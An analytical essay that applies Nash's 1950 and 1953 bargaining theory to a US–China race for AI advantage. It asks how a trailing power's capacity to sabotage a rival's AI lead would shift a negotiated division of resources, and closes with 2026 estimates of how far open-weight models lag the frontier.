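# Nash bargaining with threats and the case for spoiler capacity in trailing AI powers

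## The bargaining question and its terms

In economics, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two parties could both gain from a deal but want different terms. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash derived a formula for the terms they should expect to reach. Those terms depend heavily on what each party would have if the talks failed. In 1953, Nash extended the theory to parties who can choose that outcome by committing beforehand to what they will do without a deal. Economists mostly apply the theory to wages, prices and trade, but it also bears on rivalry between states over advanced AI.

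Suppose one state (the leading power) is ahead in AI, another (the trailing power) is behind, and each acts as a single decision-maker. The leading power will probably win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over every rival and control most future resources. The trailing power will probably end up with next to nothing. But it may be able to build spoiler capacity, the ability to stop, delay or destroy a rival's gains from AI without winning them itself. Would the trailing power be better off building that capacity? If it did, and the two sides then struck a deal, what share of future resources would it get?

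Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that states might make before AI transforms the world economy. In its numerical version of the situation, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Whichever wins a decisive strategic advantage ends up with 10,000, and the other falls to 1. Since neither knows who will win, both might prefer to agree on a division now. The essay also suggests that each side might want to keep a way of disabling the other's AI. A proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction develops this idea into a theory of deterrence.

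The premise is open to dispute. Researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, describe one camp that expects rivals to invest, imitate and catch up, eroding an early lead in AI, and another that thinks a leader could entrench itself for good. If the first camp is right, there is much less to bargain over. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* sets the standard for winning at complete world domination, and notes that this may be far harder to achieve than a threat of destruction. Spoiler capacity matters because a state with no hope of winning might still be able to wreck the prize. Reducing the world to two players is a simplification, though a common one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the race as a game between the United States and China.

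### Payoffs and deals

Nash measures what each side gets in utility, a number that represents how much a party wants an outcome. The scale is set so that the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In Nash's example, if a coin toss decides whether Mr Smith gets a Buick or a Cadillac, his utility is halfway between that of getting a Buick for sure and that of getting a Cadillac for sure.

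Utility need not rise in proportion to resources, and this matters a lot for AI because having no deal is a gamble. Forethought assumes that each state values resources by order of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. An even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit is then worth the same as a certain 100 units, although the gamble yields about 5,000 on average. A state with those preferences would give up a lot to avoid the gamble.

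Every possible agreement gives each side a utility, and each pair of utilities can be plotted as a point. These points form the set of feasible deals. Nash lets the parties agree to a lottery between deals, so the set also includes the straight line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. The efficient frontier is the outer edge of the set, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. The disagreement point, written (d1, d2), is the pair of utilities the two sides get if they make no deal. The surplus is whatever a deal adds to those utilities.

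Nash explicitly idealises both parties as highly rational, fully informed about each other's preferences, and equally skilled at bargaining. Rival governments plainly do not know each other's preferences in full.

### Nash's solution

Nash did not model the haggling. He wrote down conditions (axioms) that a reasonable outcome should meet and showed that only one rule meets them all:

- The parties never settle on a deal if another feasible deal would be better for both.
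- If the two sides' positions are exactly alike, they get equal utilities. Nash took this as the expression of equal bargaining skill.
- If the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set, and some of the deals they passed over then become unavailable, they still choose the same one.
- The units in which anyone measures utility make no difference. (Nash has no separate axiom for this. It follows from his theory of utility, in which the zero and the unit of each party's scale are arbitrary.)

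The only rule that fits is to pick the feasible deal that maximises

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2)

where u1 and u2 are the two sides' utilities from the deal and neither gets less than its disagreement payoff. In words, the parties maximise the product of their gains over having no deal. This deal is the Nash bargaining solution.

The proof that those conditions lead to a product is short. We can set the disagreement point at zero and, since units are arbitrary, rescale each party's utility so that the deal with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible deal can now have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery giving such a deal a small probability, and (1, 1) the rest, would have a product above 1. So the whole feasible set fits inside a large square that is symmetrical between the two parties and has one edge along the line u1 + u2 = 2. If every point in the square were available,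 the first two conditions would leave only (1, 1). By the third condition, removing the points that aren't feasible doesn't change that choice.

In Nash's illustration, two men, Bill and Jack, barter a handful of objects. The product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but these numbers are on different scales and can't be compared. If the parties can transfer payoff one for one, an assumption known as transferable utility, they maximize the total gain and split it equally. If Bill's and Jack's figures were in pounds, a case Nash does not work out, the best set of swaps would create a total gain of 18, and a cash payment from Bill would leave each man 9 better off.

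*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) addresses the objection that real bargainers make offers and don't know Nash's axioms. It models two parties who take turns making offers, under pressure from either impatience or the risk that talks collapse. As that pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, provided the formula uses the right disagreement point.

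### Why the fallback matters

Two sides, A and B, can divide 100 units of transferable utility as they like. If both have a fallback of 0, the product of their gains is A's share times B's share, which is highest at 50:50 (50 × 50 = 2,500, against 60 × 40 = 2,400). If A's fallback is 20 and B's is still 0, an even split gives a product of 30 × 50 = 1,500, while 60:40 gives the highest possible product, 40 × 40 = 1,600. In both cases, the division with the highest product gives each side its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted.

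| A's fallback | B's fallback | Surplus | Deal (A:B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50:50 |
| 20 | 0 | 80 | 60:40 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 50:50 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 60:40 |

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, give the general formula for a sum of 1, and for 100 units it reads:

A's share = ½ × (100 + A's fallback − B's fallback)

Each side gains half a unit in the deal for every unit it adds to its own fallback or takes away from the other side's. The table includes an example of each. If both sides start with a fallback of 20, A can reach a 60:40 split either by raising its own fallback to 40 or by lowering B's to 0.

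A side can even gain by making both fallbacks worse. Suppose A's fallback is 20 and B's is 60, so A gets 30. If A can cut B's fallback to 30 by reducing its own to 10, A's share rises to 40. A's share depends only on the difference between the fallbacks, and if the deal goes through, neither side suffers the damage. This is the simplest form of the logic behind spoiler capacity, leaving out for now what the capacity costs to build and how the other side reacts.

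Nash's 1950 theory covers only cases where neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which means the bargainers take the disagreement point as given. A trailing power that can sabotage its rival breaks that condition, so the analysis needs Nash's 1953 model.

In laboratory experiments, people's fallbacks affect how they divide a sum less than the formula implies. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had subjects divide money with fallbacks that changed from round to round, and the subjects responded only about half as much as predicted. This seems to be partly because people are drawn to an even split. In the 2017 experiment, one bargainer's fallback was worth more than half of the sum about a quarter of the time, so that bargainer would have lost money by accepting 50:50. When those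 subjects could also negotiate freely, they came close to the predicted division. A leading power that is fairly sure of winning is in a similar position, because its fallback is better than an even split (at least if it values resources in proportion to their amount). However, these experiments involved individuals and modest sums, so they provide little direct evidence about governments.

### Disagreement points, outside options and threats

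"What happens without a deal" can mean several things, and they enter the calculation differently. An outside option is the best alternative a party can get by walking away from the talks. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains it with a house sale. Aruna will sell for £50,000 or more, Mohan will pay up to £70,000, and if they are equally patient they settle on £60,000. Another buyer then offers Aruna £59,000. The price stays at £60,000, because Mohan knows that Aruna would rather sell to him for £60,000 than to the other buyer for £59,000. If the other offer had been £65,000, Mohan would have had to match it but not exceed it. An outside option therefore sets a minimum on what a party will accept, and it has no effect if it is worth less than the deal the party already expects. Using the £59,000 as Aruna's disagreement payoff in Nash's formula would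 have given a predicted price of £64,500.

An analyst has to know which kind of fallback the parties face. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish three ways for talks to fail: a party leaves for something better, an outside event cuts the talks off, or the talks go on forever. If the parties settle because they fear being cut off, the right disagreement point is the payoffs they would get after the cut-off. The AI race looks most like this case, since it continues during negotiations and a breakthrough by the leading power could end the talks. That is a judgement about how to model the race, though. If a state had to leave the talks before it could pursue victory, its prospects in the race would be an outside option and might not affect the terms at all.

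A threat is an action that a party chooses and says it will take if there is no deal. It moves the disagreement point only if the other side expects the party to carry it out. In another of Muthoo's examples, a corrupt policeman catches a thief who has stolen a million dollars, and they bargain over a bribe. The policeman threatens to report the thief, who would then lose the money and face a penalty. The bribe is half a million however severe the penalty is, because the policeman would gain nothing by making the report and the thief knows it. If the policeman could bind himself to report, and the penalty were worth another half million to the thief, the bribe by Nash's formula would be $750,000 (Muthoo does not calculate this case). The policeman can do the same harm in both versions, so the extra $250,000 comes entirely from the commitment. A trailing power that would gain nothing by wrecking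 its rival's AI after talks had failed is in the position of the policeman who has not bound himself.

All of this concerns what bargainers would do. Nash called the outcomes "fair bargains", and some economists use his axioms as a guide for arbitrators, but Binmore and colleagues write in the 1989 paper that bargaining theory of their kind has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be. A threat that moves a split from 50:50 to 60:40 doesn't make the side with 60 deserve more. The predicted deal may not be good for the world either. Forethought expects that once states know where they stand after an AI breakthrough, threat points and outside options will shape the outcome more than total welfare does.

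To answer the bargaining question for two particular states, an analyst first needs Nash's account of how parties choose their threats. The next steps are to find the disagreement point for the race without sabotage and to calculate how much spoiler capacity adds to the trailing power's share. That calculation has to account for what sabotage could really achieve and for the money the leading power will spend to make it fail. The analyst then has to ask whether the trailing power would carry out its threat if refused, and whether the leading power would keep handing over the agreed share later on. Finally, the analyst should test the result under other bargaining rules and with more than two powers.

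## Nash's 1953 model of threats, step by step

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, lets each party threaten to take actions that hurt the other. The parties can still talk and agree on a joint plan, which Nash assumes is enforceable. He treats each possible action as an abstract "strategy" and specifies only how much each party likes or dislikes the result of every pair of strategies. A trade embargo and an act of sabotage are therefore the same kind of object in this theory, and anyone who applies it to AI has to supply numbers for how much each party values each result.

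Nash reached his solution by two routes, both of which appear in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), an earlier version that RAND published. He described negotiation as a game with definite moves in which each party does whatever is best for itself, and he also argued from axioms, as he had in *The Bargaining Problem*. In *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, Duman and Trockel (2020) trace what economists now call the Nash program to this pairing. The program attempts to support axiomatic solutions with games that lead to them.

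### The order of moves

Suppose a leading power and a trailing power have 100 units to divide and can transfer payoff to each other one for one. If the talks fail, the trailing power can accept or sabotage its rival's lead. The leading power can do nothing further or give up some of its own payoff to punish the trailing power. The table shows each side's payoff in each case, with the leading power's first. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any published estimate.

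| If the talks fail | Trailing power acquiesces | Trailing power sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Leading power does nothing further | (90, 10) | (45, 5) |
| Leading power punishes | (88, 4) | (40, −10) |

The payoffs of 90 and 10 are what the two sides could expect on average if the leading power had a 90% chance of winning all 100 units and the trailing power had a 10% chance. Sabotage halves both payoffs, just as a 50% chance of destroying the whole prize would.

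Nash's negotiation has four stages:

1. Each side chooses a threat strategy, which is what it will do if there is no deal, and binds itself to it. Neither knows the other's choice yet. Acquiescing and doing nothing further also count as threat strategies, although nobody would call them threats in ordinary speech.
2. Each side learns what the other has committed to.
3. Each side makes a demand, again without knowing the other's. The demand is the lowest payoff at which it will cooperate.
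4. If some feasible deal would give both sides what they demanded, each gets exactly that. If not, both carry out their threats.

The sides make decisions only in the first and third stages, so Nash calls this "a two move game". An analyst solves it backwards, first finding the demands that would follow each pair of threats, then finding the threats the sides would choose if they foresaw those demands.

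### From threats to demands

Suppose the sides have committed to sabotage and punishment, so that failure to reach a deal would leave the leading power with 40 and the trailing power with −10. If the leading power expects its rival to demand 15, its best demand is 85, because a higher one would prevent a deal and a lower one would give up units needlessly. If the trailing power expects a demand of 85, its best demand is 15. So 85:15 is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own demand alone. But 60:40 is an equilibrium too, and so is every other division of the 100 units that leaves both sides better off than the threats would. Some equilibria involve no deal. If the leading power demands 115 and the trailing power demands 70, neither can lower its own demand enough to get a deal and still do better than it would if the talks failed.

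Nash narrowed down the equilibria by blurring the edge of the feasible set. In the original game, demands always succeed if they add up to 100 or less and always fail if they add up to even slightly more. In the "smoothed" game, the probability of success is still 1 inside the feasible set, but it falls quickly and continuously towards zero outside the set. Nash then studied what the equilibria approach as the blurred strip gets thinner.

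If the two demands are close to 85 and 15 and together lie just over the edge, each additional unit that either side demands might raise the risk of failure by 3 percentage points. The leading power has about 45 units at stake, because failure would leave it with 40 instead of 85. Demanding another unit would gain it at most 1 and add about 1.35 to its expected losses, so it should ask for less. The trailing power has only 25 at stake, so another unit would add about 0.75 to its expected losses, and it should ask for more. Both sides stop adjusting only when they have the same amount at stake. As the strip shrinks to nothing, that happens at 75:25, where each side has 35 to lose.

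The general argument covers a convex feasible set of any shape. Here xL and xT are the demands of the leading and trailing powers, each measured from that side's threat payoff, and h is the probability that the two demands succeed together. The leading power picks xL to maximise xL × h. Since it has no influence over xT, this is equivalent to maximising xL × xT × h, and the same reasoning applies to the trailing power's choice of xT. The pair of demands that maximises this product is therefore an equilibrium. Because h is 1 inside the feasible set, the pair approaches the feasible deal with the largest product of gains as the drop in h outside the set becomes steeper. That deal is the Nash bargaining solution of 1950, with the threat payoffs as the disagreement point.

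In *Games and Decisions*, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted the mathematics of Nash's smoothing but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Most later authors sided with Nash, and in 1987 Eric van Damme turned Nash's sketch into theorems. He proved that Nash's solution is the only equilibrium of the demand game that has an equilibrium of the smoothed game close to it for every smoothing in a certain broad class.

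Duman and Trockel object that the symmetry of the answer is built into this class. If the blur weighs more heavily on one side's payoff than on the other's, the same proofs work but lead to an unequal division of the gains. Every efficient division that leaves both sides some gain is stable under exactly one such weighting. Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026), in *Equilibrium and Infeasibility*, also note in passing that van Damme's concept depends on the class of penalty functions. The objection seems right. Smoothing leads to equal gains (with transferable utility) only if the risk of asking for too much bears equally on both sides, which might not hold if one government cares less about a breakdown in the talks or is slower to notice one coming. Nash assumed equal bargaining skill outright in 1950, and a similar assumption is part of the choice of how to blur the edge.

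### Choosing the threats

Once the sides know what deal each pair of threats would lead to, they can choose their threats. The deal is always on the efficient frontier, so a change of threat that gets one side a better deal gets the other a worse one. Although both sides want to reach a deal, they have no common interest in the choice of threats. Game theorists call such a game strictly competitive, and *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) uses the term for Nash's threat stage.

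With transferable utility the contest takes a very simple form. Let W be the total that a deal can divide, let dL and dT be what the leading and trailing powers would get from the threats, and let xT now be the trailing power's share of the deal. Both sides gain equally, so W − xT − dL = xT − dT, which gives

xT = (W + dT − dL) / 2

This is the earlier rule for dividing 100 units, with threat payoffs as the fallbacks. It sets the trailing power's share, and the leading power gets the rest. Threats don't change W, so they affect the terms only through the difference dL − dT. The leading power wants to maximize that difference and the trailing power wants to minimize it, so they are playing a zero-sum game over it, even though carrying out the threats may be terrible for both. *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020), a proposal for connected vehicles to trade priority at junctions, applies the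 same rule to the vehicles' bargaining.

For the leading and trailing powers, the differences and the resulting deals are:

| Leading power's threat | Trailing power's threat | No-deal payoffs | dL − dT | Deal (leading:trailing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing further | Acquiesce | (90, 10) | 80 | 90:10 |
| Do nothing further | Sabotage | (45, 5) | 40 | 70:30 |
| Punish | Acquiesce | (88, 4) | 84 | 92:8 |
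| Punish | Sabotage | (40, −10) | 50 | 75:25 |

Whatever its rival does, the trailing power does better by committing to sabotage, which cuts the difference from 80 to 40, or from 84 to 50. The leading power likewise does better by committing to punishment, which raises the difference from 80 to 84, or from 40 to 50. Sabotage and punishment are therefore the optimal threats, and the deal gives the leading power 75 and the trailing power 25. Each side gets 35 more than it would if the talks failed, so they make the deal and neither carries out its threat.

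Without these threats, the two powers would have had nothing to bargain over, because their payoffs of 90 and 10 already add up to 100 and no deal could improve on them for both sides. The threats create a surplus of 70 to share only by cutting the combined no-deal payoff to 30. The trailing power ends up with 25 instead of 10. It would have had 30 if the leading power had not been able to threaten punishment in return. That punishment would cost the leading power 5 units and the trailing power 15, which widens the gap between their no-deal payoffs by 10 and lowers the trailing power's payoff from the deal by 5.

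The 2-by-2 example is easy because each side has one threat that is best whatever the other side does. Suppose instead that the leading power can guard only one of two sites, and the trailing power can strike only one. Each then wants to know the other's choice before making its own. If the difference is 80 when the trailing power strikes the guarded site and 40 when it strikes the other, no pair of definite choices is stable. As *Pay for Intersection Priority* sets out for its vehicles, the parties then use mixed strategies, in which each commits to choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If each power gives both sites an even chance, the average difference is 60, and the deal is 80:20. The other side needs some way to check a promise to act at random. In their own model, Abreu and Pearce assume randomising devices that outsiders can verify afterwards, and point out that no one needs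 them when the optimal threats are definite actions.

If both sides can randomize over their threats, optimal threats always exist. With transferable utility, this follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which guarantees a solution to any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options. Nash proved that optimal threats also exist when utility isn't transferable.

There can be several pairs of optimal threats, but they all lead to the same deal. Suppose there were two pairs, and the leading power got more under the first. Suppose also that the leading power made its threat from the first pair while the trailing power made its threat from the second. The trailing power could not have gained by changing its threat in the first pair, so the leading power must get at least as much as under the first pair. The leading power could not have gained by changing its threat in the second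 pair, so it must get no more than under the second pair. This contradicts the assumption that it got more under the first. The argument needs a strictly competitive game, and Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, warns that uniqueness could fail with more than two players.

When utility is transferable, the result does not depend much on Nash's procedure. Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, report that all the major solutions for two-party bargaining with variable threats then give the same result, including those of Nash, John Harsanyi, Raiffa and Reinhard Selten. They divide a game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the example, the cooperative part gives each power 50 of the 100 units. The competitive part is half the 50-unit difference between the threat payoffs, so the trailing power gives up 25 units to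 the leading power.

### The same answer from axioms

Nash's second route reaches this deal without describing any negotiation. He keeps versions of his 1950 conditions and adds two about threats, which Treutlein restates:

- A side that loses some of its possible strategies cannot end up with a better result.
- For each side, there is some way to limit both sides to a single strategy each without giving that side a better result.

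The first axiom is reasonable because both parties in Nash's model can already commit to anything they are able to do. Outside the model, people sometimes gain by giving up options, as when they burn their bridges, but they gain because doing so commits them. The second axiom lets Nash use his 1950 theory. When each side has only one threat, the disagreement point is fixed, and the conditions of that theory determine the deal.

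In the example, the two axioms together determine the deal. If the leading power can only punish, the first axiom implies that it does no better than in the full game. The second implies that it still does at least as well as it would with some single pair of the remaining threats. Those pairs would give it 92 or 75, or something in between if the trailing power randomises, so the full game is worth at least 75 to the leading power. If instead the leading power has all its options and the trailing power can only sabotage, the available pairs would give the trailing power 30 or 25, or something in between. The full game is therefore worth at least 25 to the trailing power. Since there are only 100 units to divide, the deal must be exactly 75:25.

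The axiomatic derivation avoids the dispute over smoothing, but it again assumes the symmetry condition of Nash's 1950 paper. Anyone who thinks one power is the better bargainer will reject that condition and will not accept equal gains from either derivation.

### When payoff is not transferable

States may not be able to transfer utility one for one. Handing over a unit of resources might hurt the leading power very little and help the trailing power a lot. The frontier is then usually a curve, and we use its slope to weigh harm to one side against harm to the other.

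Let k be the amount of utility the trailing power would lose if the deal moved slightly along the frontier, per unit of utility that the leading power gained. Let uL and uT be the two sides' utilities from the deal. At the Nash bargaining solution,

uT − dT = k × (uL − dL)

This is the condition for the product of gains to be at its maximum, and Duman and Trockel derive it in the course of their proof. It means that two disagreement points lead to the same deal if k × dL − dT is the same for both. The trailing power gains by making that quantity smaller. So a threat that hurts both sides helps the trailing power if

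k × (harm to the leading power) > harm to itself

A threat helps the leading power if it harms the trailing power more than k times as much as it harms the leading power. With transferable utility, k is 1, so a threat always helps whoever makes it if it harms the rival more than it harms them. The trailing power's threat of sabotage easily meets this condition in the running example. When the leading power is committed to punishment, sabotage does 48 units of harm to the leading power and 14 to the trailing power.

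Treutlein gives an example with a different slope. If two players fail to agree and each does what is best for itself, both get 3. But the second player could instead take an action that would leave it with 2 and the first player with −3. Carrying out this threat would lower the second player's payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6. The slope at the resulting deal is ½, so the weighted harm to the first player is 3. This is more than the second player's loss of 1, so the threat is worth making. Under the optimal threats, the players gain 5.5 and 2.75 over the threat point, which puts the deal at 2.5 for the first player and 4.75 for the second. If the disagreement point had been (3, 3), the Nash bargaining solution would have given them 4 each (Treutlein doesn't work out this comparison). The first player's 2.5 is also less than the 3 it would have got with no deal and no threat.

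For AI, k could be far from 1. If both states value resources by order of magnitude, as Forethought assumes, then k equals the leading power's share of resources divided by the trailing power's. At a 75:25 division, k is 3, because moving one unit from the trailing power to the leading power would reduce the trailing power's holdings by 4% and raise the leading power's by only 1.3%. The trailing power could then benefit from a threat that, if carried out, would reduce its own resources by up to three times as many orders of magnitude as its rival's. Some destructive threats would still not be worthwhile, because on such a scale a small state that drops from 10 units to 1 loses as much as a large one that drops from 1,000 to 100.

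### Why the threats must be binding

Nash assumes that if negotiation fails, both sides carry out their threats, whether or not they still want to. The 75:25 deal depends entirely on this assumption. If the talks failed and both sides were free to choose again, the leading power would not punish, because it would lose 2 units by punishing if its rival acquiesced and 5 if its rival sabotaged. The trailing power would not sabotage either, because it would lose 5 units by sabotaging if it were not punished and 14 if it were. The leading power would end up with 90 and the trailing power with 10, which is the outcome in the only cell of the table where neither side uses its optimal threat. If both sides foresaw this, the trailing power would get 10 from the negotiation instead of 25.

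Treutlein concludes that the threat point may be the wrong concept for bargaining between humans, to the extent that they cannot credibly commit to carrying out threats. He also thinks it reasonable that a rational party would refuse to give in to coercion. If so, a threat should not set the disagreement point, even if the party making it is bound by it. Abreu and Pearce offer some support for Nash's approach. In their model, rational bargainers can secure almost their Nash payoff by imitating a stubborn type who never accepts less and carries out Nash's threat while waiting.

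## Setting the no-deal outcome between a leading and a trailing power

The calculation with threats started from no-deal payoffs of 90 for the leading power and 10 for the trailing power. Those payoffs depend on four judgements: what the two sides are dividing, how much each values a larger share, how likely the leading power is to win a decisive strategic advantage (p), and what the loser keeps. Changing any of them can change the deal, even if neither side makes a threat.

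In that example, the prize is 100 units whoever wins, every unit is worth the same, p is 0.9 and the loser keeps nothing. Assuming a fixed prize probably makes racing look better than it is. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) could start a war between great powers or end with the winner losing control of its own system. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. If there were a 10% chance that the race left both sides with nothing, the no-deal payoffs would be 81 and 9, and Nash's formula would give a deal of 86:14. The trailing power would get a better deal because the shared danger lowers the leader's no-deal payoff by 9 units and its own by only 1.

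### Forethought's model of the race

Forethought assumes that exactly one side wins the 10,000 units and that the other drops from 10 units to 1. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so victory is worth 4 and defeat is worth 0. If the leading power wins with probability p, its expected utility without a deal is 4p and the trailing power's is 4(1 − p).

The essay turns these utilities back into resources by means of certainty equivalents. A side's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that it would find exactly as good as the gamble of having no deal:

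Leading power: 10^(4p)

Trailing power: 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, each power's certainty equivalent is 100 units. At p = 0.9, the leading power's is about 3,981 and the trailing power's is about 2.5. Both sides prefer a deal if it gives each more than its certainty equivalent, and the surplus is the 10,000 units minus the two certainty equivalents.

An even split gives each side 5,000 units, which has a logarithm of about 3.7. The leading power prefers this split to racing as long as 4p is less than 3.7, or p is below about 92%. The trailing power prefers it as long as p is above about 8%. So even a state that expected a 90% chance of winning would rather take half of everything than race. At p = 0.99, the leading power would insist on at least 91% of the total, and the trailing power would settle for as little as 0.01%.

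Forethought assumes that the two sides agree on p, but with its numbers a deal would still be possible if each side were confident of winning. If each believed it had a 90% chance, each would want at least 3,981 units, and the total of 7,962 would fit within the 10,000 available (Forethought does not calculate this case). If utility were linear, meaning that it rose in proportion to resources, each would want at least 9,000 and there would be no deal.

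### Which deal Nash's formula picks

Forethought leaves the division of the surplus to negotiation. Nash's formula picks out one division. If t is the trailing power's fraction of the 10,000 units, the formula maximises

(log10(10,000 × (1 − t)) − 4p) × (log10(10,000 × t) − 4(1 − p))

The first three columns of the table below are Forethought's. The last two are new arithmetic on its numbers.

| p | Surplus from a deal (log utility) | Surplus as % of total | Trailing power's share, linear utility | Trailing power's share, log utility |
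|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,800 | 98.0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 6,016 | 60.2% | 10% | 11.5% |
| 0.95 | 3,688 | 36.9% | 5% | 6.2% |
| 0.99 | 879 | 8.8% | 1% | 1.5% |

The two kinds of utility lead to similar shares, but for very different reasons. With linear utility, the sides' average payoffs at p = 0.9 are about 9,000 and 1,000. Like the earlier payoffs of 90 and 10, these use up the whole prize, so the formula returns what each side expected anyway. (Strictly, a deal would cost them one unit between them, because in Forethought's set-up the loser keeps its 1 unit on top of the winner's 10,000.)

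With log utility, the deal works as insurance. Suppose the sides agree on an 88.5:11.5 split at p = 0.9. If the leading power would have won, the deal leaves it with about 8,850 units instead of 10,000, a loss of only 0.05 orders of magnitude. If it would have lost, it has 8,850 units instead of 1, a gain of 3.95. Its average gain is about 0.35. The trailing power gains about 2.66 on average, because nine times out of ten it has roughly 1,150 units instead of 1.

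The trailing power gains much more than its rival, yet it gets only 11.5% of the resources. At an even split, the leading power's gain would be 0.10 and the trailing power's 3.30. Moving to an 88.5:11.5 split multiplies the first gain by 3.5 and reduces the second by only a fifth, so the product of the two rises. Nash's formula divides the surplus equally only when utility is transferable, which it isn't here, because a unit of resources is worth far more to the side that has fewer of them. Halving the surplus in the table would therefore be wrong. At p = 0.9, it would give the trailing power its 2.5 units plus half of 6,016, or 30% of the total.

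We don't know which kind of utility fits real governments. Katzke and Futerman model states as putting survival first, which suggests a strong aversion to ending up with 1 unit. A government that wanted as much of the future as possible to run on its own principles might value the last thousand units almost as much as the first. The two sides may also have different utilities, and the side that fears a breakdown more settles for less. At p = 0.9, if the leading power has linear utility and the trailing power has log utility, Nash's formula gives the trailing power about 1.9%. If we swap the two utilities, it gets about 38%. The choice of utility therefore matters more than it appears to in the table, where raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the trailing power's share by only about 10 percentage points.

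The amount the loser keeps has little effect on the shares as long as it is a tiny fraction of the total. If the loser kept its present 10 units instead of falling to 1, the trailing power's share at p = 0.9 would be about 12% with log utility, although the leading power would then narrowly refuse an even split. If the loser kept a tenth of the total and the winner got the other 9,000 units, the trailing power's share would rise to 18% with linear utility and about 19.5% with log utility.

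### Settling early

Forethought also argues that the sides do best to settle early. If p is their best estimate, they should expect its average value tomorrow to equal its value today. But the surplus falls more when p moves away from even odds than it rises when p moves the same distance towards them. Suppose p is 0.9 now and news in the coming year will change it to either 0.81 or 0.99, with equal chances. The surplus is 6,016 units today but will average only about 4,570 after the news.

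According to Forethought, the leading power still has some reason to hold out, because its average certainty equivalent rises as news comes in. The trailing power may therefore have to compensate it for settling now and giving up better leverage later. This step seems mistaken for a state with log utility. Such a state cares about its expected utility, and its expected utility from racing stays at 4p on average whatever news it is waiting for. By Nash's formula, the leading power in this example would lose almost nothing by waiting, but the trailing power would lose a great deal. The trailing power values the prospect of a later deal only as much as 560 units for certain, and it could get about 1,150 by settling now.

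### How far behind the followers are

All of these figures take p as given. The closest thing to a measurement of p is the lag between the best AI models and the ones that follow. Most estimates of this lag compare closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest closed models are American and the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the lag also roughly indicates the gap between the two countries.

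In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of what models can do. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The scores are imprecise, however. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 with an interval from about 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch also estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a gap of between four and 14 months.

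In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched only one that was almost seven months older. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

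Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can differ by months depending on the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. AISI found the same model about five months behind on its short cyber tasks.

An average lag can also hide a complete absence of the most advanced abilities. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. But in a second test of 41 tasks, it never reached the most severe outcome, while the best US models reached it in 20 tasks on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, sees the results as support for allegations of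 distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the allegations are right, distillation may bring a follower close to the leader on familiar tasks without giving it all of the leader's abilities.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 disagree about whether the US lead in AI over China is shrinking or growing. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. In the latest comparison, on the LiveBench benchmark, DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Tom's Hardware's later *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It projects that the lag could reach nine months if US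 companies manage to prevent distillation.

The 3% figure deserves little weight. A percentage difference in scores doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in time or ability, and on another index Tom's Hardware lists the leading American model at 65 and the leading Chinese model at 47. A lag of four to eight months is a fair reading of the evidence from 2026.

### Why a lag does not give the odds

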